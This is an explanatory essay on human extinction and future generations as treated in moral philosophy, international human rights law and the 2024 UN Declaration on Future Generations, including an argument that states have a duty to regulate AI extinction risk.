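# Human extinction and future generations in human rights law, theories of justice and welfare accounting

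## What human extinction would take away, and three ways of counting it

If humans went extinct, everyone alive at the time would die and no one else would ever be born. Most of the moral and legal disagreement about extinction concerns the second of these effects. Human rights lawyers, philosophers who write about justice between generations, and longtermists (who hold that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority today, or the leading one) treat it differently, and some give it no weight.

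Sustained writing on the subject is recent. The philosopher Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, attributes the delay to two beliefs that most people in the West held until the nineteenth century. One was the Great Chain of Being, the idea that nature contained a complete series of creatures and that a perfect God would never let any kind of creature disappear. The naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited it in the early 1800s. The other was the Christian belief that the end of the world would bring believers eternal life, which meant that humanity could not simply vanish. According to Torres, philosophers have compared a range of views about the ethics of extinction only since about 2015, and much of the vocabulary is still unsettled.

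### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

Some researchers use a looser definition of extinction than "no surviving members". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the American research organisation RAND prepared for the US government, notes that some research treats humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. A few thousand survivors might die out or might found a new population, so this threshold depends on a guess about recovery, whereas a threshold of zero doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a species whose members can no longer reproduce is not extinct while any of them are alive, and that inferring extinction from infertility requires further biological and technological assumptions.

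People also disagree about who counts as human. Torres reports that many futurists include any successors we might have, even entirely non-biological ones. On their definition, humanity could outlast *Homo sapiens* if, for example, digital minds took over. So of two people who oppose "human extinction", one may want to preserve the species while the other would be content to see it replaced. In the ordinary sense, human extinction means the end of *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes afterwards.

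An existential catastrophe is either extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without hastening extinction. Greaves adds that the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction inevitable, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature.

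The U.S. Code's *Title 6* (2022) defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition is narrower than the philosophers'. For example, a permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense but falls outside the statutory definition.

The wider concept requires a judgment about which of humanity's prospects were worth having. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, raise this objection against Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definitions shaped the field. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. They argue that this puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They propose studying extinction separately from the ethics of extinction.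 This separation is useful for comparing moral views, because people who hold different views can still agree on whether humanity has gone extinct.

Global catastrophe has no agreed threshold. The U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) sets the threshold at the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. RAND cites a paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office that sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 would meet. A quarter of today's population is about two billion people, 200 times the death toll in the UN paper's threshold.

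Civilisation collapse is a process, which RAND takes to be a fairly rapid social and political breakdown, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. Collapse might lead to extinction, for instance by leaving survivors unable to deflect an asteroid, or people might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another. People live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

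### The two losses

In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear weapons, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the cancellation of all future generations, which he judged "in a sense even huger". He imagined a world in which people could no longer have children. No one's life would be shortened, but the species would end once the existing population had died in the ordinary way. In a nuclear war both losses would happen together, and Schell feared that people overwhelmed by the thought of billions of deaths would never notice the loss of future generations.

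Schell's example does not perfectly isolate the second loss, because part of what troubles us is the harm to living people who want children and cannot have them. In a cleaner case, everybody freely decides not to have children. Someone who finds nothing wrong with that probably cares about extinction only for what it does to the living.

Torres makes the same distinction between Going Extinct, the process, with whatever suffering and early death it involves, and Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Two people may agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad, one because of what would happen to the roughly eight billion people now alive, and the other mainly because of the far larger number who might have followed. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that number at 500 trillion over the next ten million years. The first person replies that nobody can be harmed by never existing.

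Future generations, in the strict sense, are people who do not yet exist but may exist later. Politicians often use the phrase to mean today's children, but those children are already alive, so their deaths belong to the first loss.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument that the second loss is the greater one takes up about a page near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984) asks the reader to weigh three outcomes against one another:

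1. Peace.
2. Nuclear war, in which 99 of every 100 people then alive die.
3. Nuclear war, which nobody survives.

Everyone can agree that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the first, between peace and the war that kills 99%. If deaths are all that count, they are right. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second a further 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit nevertheless believed that the second difference was "very much greater".

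The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we compress that possible history into a single day and take civilisation to be 5,000 years old, everything so far has occupied less than half a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors could have descendants who rebuild civilisation. If the war also killed the remaining 80 million people, nearly all of that possible history would be lost with them.

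The difference between Parfit's second and third outcomes depends on what happens to the surviving 1%. If they had no chance of lasting more than a generation or two, the two outcomes would differ very little, even by Parfit's reckoning. If they survived but never rebuilt, the difference would be larger, but smaller than if they rebuilt civilisation. According to RAND, how a civilisation might recover from collapse is poorly understood, so the size of the difference is partly an empirical question.

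Parfit expected two groups to accept his comparison. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would agree because extinction vastly reduces the happiness there could be. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had already called the destruction of mankind by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness but cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. One can therefore accept the comparison without adding up anybody's well-being. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a further position, on which humanity is itself valuable and we have reason to conserve it.

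Parfit's guess about most people has some support. Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford put his comparison to members of the British public, but had the middle outcome kill 80% of people instead of 99%. According to the British Psychological Society, 1,251 people took part, split among five versions of the question, and most of those who saw the plain version ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst. Torres cites the same research for the finding that most people see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Cremer and Kemp add that answers in this research depend heavily on how the question is framed. A survey can show what people believe about the two differences, but it cannot test Parfit's claim that most people are mistaken.

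People can reject the argument without disputing any of its facts. Torres explains their position in terms of what happens when the last person dies. Parfit thinks the badness of the catastrophe rises sharply at that moment, whereas his opponents think it levels off because nobody remains for whom things could be worse.

### Whose right, whose share, how much well-being

Behind these reactions lie different ideas of what a harm is. On the **rights view**, a harm is a breach of a duty owed to someone who holds a right, so the question to ask is: *whose right is breached?* On the **justice view** it is an unfair division of benefits, burdens or risks, here between generations, and the question becomes: *who gets an unfair share?* On the **welfare view** a harm is a loss of well-being, added up over everyone affected: *how much well-being is lost?*

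Suppose that in 2040 an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory that its government licensed but never inspected, and kills everyone on Earth within months.

A lawyer who holds the rights view can point to a victim for every death, since each person alive in 2040 had a right to life. The government may have broken a positive obligation, which is a state's legal duty to act to protect a right as well as not violate it. But the lawyer cannot name anyone who would have been born in 2050, and has to explain how a person who never exists could hold a right against the laboratory. Contractualists, who judge conduct by principles that no one could reasonably reject, face the same limit. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, lists four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing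 people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that only the last two are admissible on a contractualist approach.

The justice view focuses on how benefits and risks were shared in the years before the outbreak. People who profited from cheap, uninspected research in the 2020s and died peacefully in the 2030s took the benefits and left the risk to others. A child born in 2035 inherited that risk and lived for five years. The death toll alone does not show this unfairness, because no one survived anywhere. RAND observes that definitions of existential risk such as Bostrom's cover how widely a harm spreads but not which communities bear it, and expects many of the processes that might lead to extinction to fall hardest on vulnerable people. It is harder to say what the justice view implies about the people who would have come after 2040. Because they never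 exist, they receive no share of anything, and it is not obvious that this is unfair to them.

On the welfare view, the first loss is the total harm to everyone alive. For a woman of thirty who would have had fifty more good years, the harm is the loss of those years plus her suffering in the epidemic. Holders of the welfare view disagree about whether to also count the people who would have lived later. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, including that of additional people, so the sum includes everyone who would have lived after 2040, and they may account for most of it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. In an essay left unfinished in 2017, Parfit describes optimists who think most lives are worth living but deny that the end of human history would be bad, because they accept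 a principle of this kind.

Greaves is more cautious, holding that the total view quite naturally implies that premature extinction would be enormously bad, but that it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies. Adding up well-being also does not guarantee that extinction counts as bad. Some philosophers give reducing suffering strong priority over increasing happiness, and others think humans do so much damage to other species that early human extinction would be a net gain. Those who hold the welfare view therefore disagree about the second loss among themselves, as well as with those who hold the other two views.

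AI risk lists are the taxonomies, treaties, statements, codes and surveys that name or rank the harms AI may cause. Some put extinction first and others omit it. The death of everyone alive is a grave harm on all three views, so a narrow idea of harm may not be enough to explain the omission. This leaves open whether the lists differ over what harm is or over what is likely.

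## Human rights law and the right to life of people now living

A lawyer who wanted to show, before the 2040 outbreak, that the government was already breaking the law would start with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, and its Article 3 gives everyone the right to life, liberty and security of person. The Covenant, unlike the Declaration, is a treaty. Its Article 6 gives every human being an "inherent right to life", requires the law to protect that right, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life.

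### How the right works

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes interpretations of it, known as general comments. The fullest interpretation of Article 6 is its *General comment No. 36* (2018). General comments are guidance and do not bind states as the treaty does, but governments take them seriously. *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that 23 states and 107 non-governmental organisations commented on the first draft of No. 36.

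States have a duty to respect the right to life, which means that their own agents must not kill arbitrarily, and a duty to ensure it, which means protecting people from others. The duty to respect life has exceptions. For example, police may use lethal force when nothing else will stop an attacker from killing. The Committee holds that a killing can be arbitrary even if national law allows it, if it is unjust, unnecessary or disproportionate. States may not suspend the right, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

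If a private company ran the laboratory in the 2040 example, the company itself would not breach the Covenant. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) explains that human rights law places obligations on states alone. The UN asks businesses to respect human rights through a set of principles, but following them is voluntary.

The government, however, has a positive obligation to protect people from the company. The Committee describes this as due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, provided the measures do not impose a disproportionate burden on it. Because the obligation is to make reasonable efforts, a government that saw the danger, inspected the laboratory and enforced sensible rules would have met it even if the virus had escaped.

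Courts differ on how much a government must know before the obligation applies. The strictest test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate regional treaty. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a shooting that the victims' family thought the London police should have prevented. The Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the lives of particular people. This test works for cases such as a witness who has received death threats, but it fits extinction badly because extinction threatens everyone rather than particular people, and its timing may be unknown.

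The same court treats dangerous industries differently. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people who lived beside it. For hazardous activities like this, a state must regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, and make operators take practical steps to protect the public, even if it doesn't know in advance who might die. A government that licensed a virus laboratory and never inspected it would not meet these requirements.

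For the Human Rights Committee, a threat need only be reasonably foreseeable, not immediate, but its timing still matters. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a group of Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had done too little about rising seas, which they expected to make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee considered a danger that far off and found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home, family life and culture. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect or relocate them.

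### Why only prevention matters

Many of a state's duties under Article 6 begin after a death. The state must investigate, prosecute whoever was responsible, provide reparation and keep the next of kin informed. After extinction there would be no investigators, courts, defendants or next of kin. Only the preventive duties could make a difference, and someone would have to enforce them while the danger was still only a risk.

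The Committee allows for this, because it holds that a state may violate Article 6 by failing to deal with a threat that never kills anyone. A person living near the laboratory in 2039 could therefore have a case, but such complaints are hard to win. In 1997 the European Court ruled against residents near a Swiss nuclear power station who wanted a tribunal to review the renewal of its licence, because they had not shown that the plant put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. The ruling concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but people challenging a remote catastrophe face the same difficulty.

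### What the law says about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the only potential cause of human extinction that international judges have examined at length. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The International Court of Justice (1996) replied with an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding.

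Some states had argued that any use of nuclear weapons would violate Article 6. The Court agreed that the right to life still applies in wartime, but held that the law of armed conflict determines which wartime killings are arbitrary, so the right to life added no separate test. The Court also accepted that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". Several states argued that the danger of escalation made any nuclear response disproportionate. The judges declined to quantify that danger and told states only to bear it in mind.

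The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that international law contains no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. It also held, by the President's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that threatening or using them would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. It could not say whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them.

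The case the International Court of Justice left open is arguably among the most dangerous, since a nuclear power facing destruction has little reason to hold back. The Court cited every state's fundamental right to survival in explaining its uncertainty, but did not weigh any right of humanity to survive against it.

The Human Rights Committee has gone further than the International Court of Justice. In 1984 it called for a prohibition on producing, testing, possessing, deploying and using nuclear weapons, and for states to recognise all of these as crimes against humanity. Its general comment 36 makes a weaker claim about criminality, but describes the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction as "incompatible with respect for the right to life", with no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. Clark and colleagues point out that "incompatible" is stronger than the Court's wording,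 which said that the use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict.

The comment leaves several questions open. The Committee wrote that threat or use "may" be a crime under international law, which could mean either that some cases are crimes or that the law does not yet make any of them crimes. It told states to destroy their stockpiles "in accordance with their international obligations", which may vary with the treaties each state has ratified. It also accepted that killing in accordance with the law of armed conflict is generally not arbitrary, which reopens the question the Court could not answer.

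### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

No court has applied these rules to extinction by artificial intelligence. Druzin and colleagues argue that the rules already require states to act. Their argument has five premises:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but they generally agree that the probability is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.
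3. Precaution is a general principle of international law, which covers health and technology as well as the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats that are not yet imminent, whether these come from officials, companies or no human agent at all.
5. Where a threat to life is large and grave but uncertain, precaution is part of that obligation.

They conclude that every state must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, whoever is developing it.

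The third premise is the easiest to attack. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, and treaties on climate change, biodiversity and marine pollution include versions of it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states. In 2024 the full Tribunal held that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gas pollution of the sea. European Union courts have extended the principle to public health and consumer safety. However, a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues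 cite both in their footnotes. The authorities available to them in early 2025 supported precaution well in environmental law but left its status unsettled for technology in general.

Lawyers also disagree about how strong the precautionary principle is. On a strong reading, a state must act against a serious but uncertain threat. On a weaker reading, it may act, and other states cannot object merely because its evidence was incomplete. The weaker reading would help a government defend restrictions on AI against a trade complaint, but it would not support the conclusion that a government breaches its obligations by doing nothing about AI.

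The argument might work without the third premise if precaution is already part of the right to life, because its status in the rest of international law would then hardly matter. But the precedents for this are also narrower than the conclusion. A paragraph about the environment in general comment 36 tells states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". The Inter-American Court of Human Rights linked precaution to the right to life in 2017, again for environmental damage. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on precaution after a cyanide spill at a gold mine, but under the right to private and family life.

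A court would have to reason by analogy to apply these cases to AI. The analogy is fair, because the rules exist to protect people's lives and it makes no difference to the victims whether pollution or a computer system killed them. Yuval Shany, the lead author of general comment 36, said that a state which ignored the causes of a violation would be "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". His point applies equally to AI, though a court could still decide to leave such an extension for governments to negotiate.

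### Is extinction by AI foreseeable?

Governments have been warned about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing this risk should be a global priority. A few months later, the UN Secretary-General spoke of an "existential threat".

However, knowing that experts are worried is not quite the same as foreseeing a threat. In the Istanbul case, two years before the tip exploded, an expert report had warned the authorities about methane there. For AI, Druzin and colleagues themselves write that the danger is hard to determine because much of it lies in our inability to predict what the risk is.

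If the evidence makes extinction reasonably foreseeable, the ordinary positive obligation applies and precaution adds little to their argument. Otherwise, the argument rests entirely on precaution, its least settled part. A non-zero probability of extinction cannot be enough by itself, since the same could be said of many technologies that nobody thinks states must regulate as threats to human survival.

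In 2011 the Law of the Sea chamber set a more workable standard, holding that precaution applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The risks from AI would have a reasonable chance of meeting it, because leading researchers have publicly warned about them. The chamber was considering seabed mining, though, and did not say how probable a risk must be.

### What the duty would require, and of whom

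Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. The cases on dangerous activities suggest that a state would have to keep assessing the risks, license and supervise development, and make developers take practical precautions. The state would have some freedom to choose its means, and the cases do not clearly require it to halt development.

At one point Druzin and colleagues go much further, arguing that states should keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. This would place the burden of proof on developers. They acknowledge that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. The Human Rights Committee has come close to it for autonomous weapons. In the Committee's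 view, states should not develop and put such weapons into operation without first establishing that their use would conform with the right to life.

Critics of AI regulation object to the cost. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while there is no consensus that it poses existential risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution requires states to choose cost-effective measures, but does not require each measure's benefits to outweigh its costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which no one can assign a probability.

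Their reply does not solve the problem, because some of the burdens also put lives at risk. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life. A rule that delayed a treatment for a common disease would endanger people whom Article 6 also protects. A court could consider this danger under the Committee's limit on disproportionate burdens, but that limit provides no formula for deciding the matter.

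Most people live in countries without a leading AI developer, so it matters a great deal to them whether a state's duty extends to people abroad. In general comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee says that a state must ensure that activities on its territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with the right to life of people abroad, if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably widens the usual test, from whether a state has power over the person to whether it has power over that person's enjoyment of the right.

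On this reading, the United States would owe a duty to someone in Kenya whom an American developer put at risk. Kenya could do little about a developer with no presence there except cooperate with other governments, which Druzin and colleagues think precaution also requires. Enforcement is even harder because the United States has ratified the Covenant but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has ratified neither. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also customary law, which applies to states outside the treaty. China would therefore have the duty too, but customary law would not provide a court to enforce it.

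### Postericide

Criminal law can apply directly to individuals, including company directors and scientists, whom human rights law leaves governments to regulate. In *Endangering humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide. A person would commit it through intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is "fit to bring about near human extinction".

Existing international crimes are a poor fit for acts that risk human extinction. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that even a nuclear attack would count as genocide only if the attacker had that intent. Humanity is not a group of this kind, and a scientist who risks everyone's lives may not want anybody to die. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, crimes against humanity require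 a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and the accused must know about the attack. Running a laboratory carelessly is not such an attack. The statute also does not specifically prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, because the states that negotiated it could not agree to do so.

Postericide would fill the gap in two ways. A prosecutor would have to prove only recklessness, not an intent to end humanity. And because creating the danger would itself be the crime, a court could try the laboratory's directors in 2039, without waiting for an extinction that would leave no court to try them.

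McKinnon's definition of the crime would need to be more precise before a court could use it. A single careless experiment is probably not "systematic", though years of experiments with known safety failures might be. It is also unclear how likely a disaster must be before conduct is "fit" to cause it. McKinnon intends the crime to protect both present and future people, but someone who cared only about people now living could also support it.

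### Limits on prevention

Human rights also restrict what a government may do to prevent extinction. Voeneky (2018), in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, starts from the premise that humans are fully responsible for the risks their science and technology create. Voeneky observes that debates about governing these risks had left out human rights law, and asks whether it could be one of the foundations of a legitimate system of governance. Some scientists have claimed that human society cannot define what it wants. Voeneky argues that this claim is weaker than it looks if binding human rights can serve as a foundation, presumably because states have already agreed on some of what they want.

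These restrictions could matter in an emergency, because general comment 36 allows intentional killing only where it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. In 2039, the government would have had a duty to inspect the laboratory, and perhaps to close it, because the danger was foreseeable. But its police could not have shot the scientists, because the danger was not yet imminent. Under human rights law, the scientists have the same right to life as the billions of people they endanger, although someone who simply compared expected deaths might think the shooting justified.

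Under this body of law, the 2040 outbreak would involve billions of violations, one for each person then alive. Judges and the Committee mention future generations, whose rights are a separate legal question. But when the International Court of Justice warned of genetic defects and illness in later generations, it meant people who would be born and suffer. After extinction there would be no such people, so those who would otherwise have been born after 2040 do not add to the number of violations.

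## Future generations in law and the 2024 UN Declaration

Governments have often made promises to people who do not yet exist. The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a resolve to save "succeeding generations" from war, and many environmental treaties mention future generations in their preambles. The fullest promise so far is the UN *Declaration on Future Generations*, which world leaders adopted at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. It is one of two annexes to the Pact for the Future, along with the Global Digital Compact.

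### What governments promised

The Declaration's preamble defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This excludes today's children, though lawyers had not agreed on whether to exclude them. Nolan (2024) argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that confusion over the definition limits what courts and litigators can do.

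The second half of the definition assumes that there will be later generations. If the virus kills everyone in 2040, the people who would have been born in 2050 never inherit the planet, so they don't meet the definition and no government can have broken a promise to them. The Declaration would still cover some of the dead, because a child born in 2035 did not exist when governments adopted it in 2024 and did inherit the planet, if only for five years. If extinction came later, more of its victims would be people the Declaration covers, but the definition would still leave out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

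The Declaration uses the phrase "needs and interests" eleven times but never expressly gives future generations rights. One principle promises respect for the human rights of "all", and a lawyer could argue that this includes people not yet born. A right gives its holder a claim that someone has to meet or answer for, whereas a government can weigh an interest against the interests of today's voters and decide against it without breaking the Declaration.

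Two of the Declaration's commitments are relevant to extinction, though neither mentions it. Governments pledge to harness new technologies and mitigate the associated risks through effective governance, although much of the sentence containing this pledge is about digital divides and technology transfer. They also promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges", and to use foresight to avoid risks, without making the poorest people bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Licensing and inspecting virus laboratories would be a good way to fulfil both commitments, but much weaker measures would also satisfy them, because neither sets a standard that a government could clearly fail to meet.

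The Declaration does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "artificial intelligence". The absence of AI may mean little, since governments dealt with it in the Global Digital Compact. The absence of any mention of human survival is stranger, because the Declaration makes a promise to future generations, who will exist only if humanity survives.

The Declaration is not legally binding. It is part of a General Assembly resolution, which records what governments intend but which courts cannot enforce as they would a treaty. Three months before the Summit, *Safeguarding human rights for future generations* (Cegonho, 2024), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, predicted that the Declaration would create legally binding obligations and help governments monitor global existential risks, but neither prediction came true.

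Governments adopted the Pact and both annexes by consensus. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in matters of national sovereignty, but the amendment failed. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's delegate complained that no member state was satisfied with the text.

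### How the rights disappeared from the drafts

Jamaica and the Netherlands led the negotiations on the Declaration. Their first text, the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, dates from March 2024. The draft included rights for future generations to thrive in prosperity, to achieve sustainable development and to enjoy the highest standard of health. Another paragraph referred to fulfilling their "needs, interests and rights".

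Later drafts removed these rights over the next five months. In May, the United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* kept only the right to health, which was still in the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* in July. In August, the *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* retained a right to health but no longer named future generations as its holders.

| Version | Thriving in prosperity | Health | Special Envoy for Future Generations |
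|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, March | "Rights" of future generations, which states must guarantee | "Rights" of future generations, which states guarantee | States "encourage" an appointment (one of several options) |
| First revision, May | "Ability", which states must guarantee | Future generations will enjoy "the same right" | Unchanged |
| Second revision, July | "Opportunity", which states must ensure | States protect "the right of future generations" | States "request" an appointment (one of several options) |
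| Third revision, August | Unchanged | States protect "the right", with no holder named | States "take note" of a proposal |
| Final text, September | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The language of duty also weakened. In the zero draft, leaders reaffirmed their "obligations to future generations", but by July this had become a "pledge".

The zero draft would also have had leaders acknowledge that present challenges, if left alone, would compound the harm to future generations, and that these challenges are "now more foreseeable than in the past". Negotiators had removed both statements by May, perhaps only to shorten a long sentence. But a state's positive obligation to protect life depends on whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable, so a litigant could have made good use of the admission.

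Two other changes concern dangerous technology. The first two revisions, like the zero draft, called for "safe, secure" and trustworthy technology, whereas the final text promotes the "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology. A virus can escape even from a laboratory whose staff are using it responsibly, so a government that cares about safety has to look at the technology as well as its users. The August revision also included a commitment to seek a world without nuclear weapons. The final Declaration omits it, although the Pact addresses nuclear disarmament separately.

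None of these drafts mentioned human extinction, so the negotiators had nothing to remove.

The legal commentary *Back to the Future?* attributes the retreat from rights to some authoritarian governments. These governments, supported by the Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries, proposed a focus on sustainable development instead of human rights. Several Western governments, especially in the European Union, wanted more human rights language. The commentary calls the outcome regrettable but accepts that it fits existing international law, where most references to future generations are aspirational or confined to preambles. Some lawyers think the outcome was right. Stephen Humphreys, for example, argues that international law should continue to focus on people now alive.

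### Existential risks in the Pact

The Declaration is annexed to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, which does mention existential risk. In the Pact's second paragraph, leaders state that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make".

It is notable that governments agreed on this, but the opening of the Pact doesn't define "existential", and politicians use the word loosely. Cegonho's report, for example, calls the climate crisis the biggest existential emergency facing humankind, in a passage about whether later generations will be able to meet their needs. In the Pact, the leaders go on to warn of "a future of persistent crisis and breakdown". This sounds more like collapse than extinction, because a crisis can persist only if there are survivors.

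The Pact's practical provisions also assume survivors. In Action 54, for example, member states ask the Secretary-General to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks", which are events that severely disrupt a large share of the world's countries and people. According to the United Nations' progress page, *Action 54(a)*, UN staff had set up a task team by April 2025 and prepared a short paper with definitions by June, and were due to consult member states next. Faster coordination could keep a pandemic from causing human extinction, but it depends on there being survivors to coordinate.

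The Pact includes a statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Back to the Future?* notes that several governments reaffirmed their commitment to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that none of the five recognised nuclear powers has joined it.

### What has happened since 2024

The Declaration's most visible follow-up was to be a Special Envoy for Future Generations, to speak for long-term interests within the UN. A few weeks after the Summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, announced that the Secretary-General would appoint someone "in the coming weeks". According to *Future Generations in Global Governance*, a progress report by Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations (Tilbury, 2026), the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and the proposed UN budget for 2026 left it out. The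 report adds that UN officials finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal anyway. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, another tracking page, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and reforms.

Campaigners have suggested paying for the envoy with philanthropic money. SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* lists the envoy's duties as helping governments to apply the Declaration, connecting it to other negotiations and supporting its use within the UN. The envoy could draw attention to a risk of extinction, but would have no power to stop a government from taking that risk.

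Tilbury reports that the Secretary-General's office is building a network of officials responsible for future generations across UN bodies, and planned its first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a group of supportive governments. On 14 July 2026, the President of the General Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the Pact for the Future. The Assembly will formally review the Declaration during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General has to prepare a report for the review.

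The Assembly has also kept using the Declaration's language. In June 2026 it voted 153 to 1 to proclaim 2027–2036 the International Decade of Strengthening of Peace for Future Generations. Xinhua's *UNGA proclaims 2027-2036 as Int'l Decade of Strengthening of Peace* (2026) reports that the resolution again refers to safeguarding the "needs and interests" of future generations, and that any activities must rely on voluntary contributions.

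The European Union has moved faster. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, with a commissioner responsible for it and a progress report due in early 2028. The measures Tilbury describes include checking how major proposals affect young people, widening access to housing and education, and creating an index of inequality between generations. These mostly concern how living people of different ages, and those who follow them, share resources, rather than whether future generations will exist.

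### The perpetuation of humankind

In November 1997, UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. The UN's tracking page describes the 2024 Declaration, which is also non-binding, as the first international agreement to enshrine the goal of safeguarding future generations' needs and interests, but the 1997 text has the same phrase in its first article.

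Rights were contentious then too. Campaigners, including the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, had wanted a bill of rights for future generations, but UNESCO's member states settled on a declaration of responsibilities.

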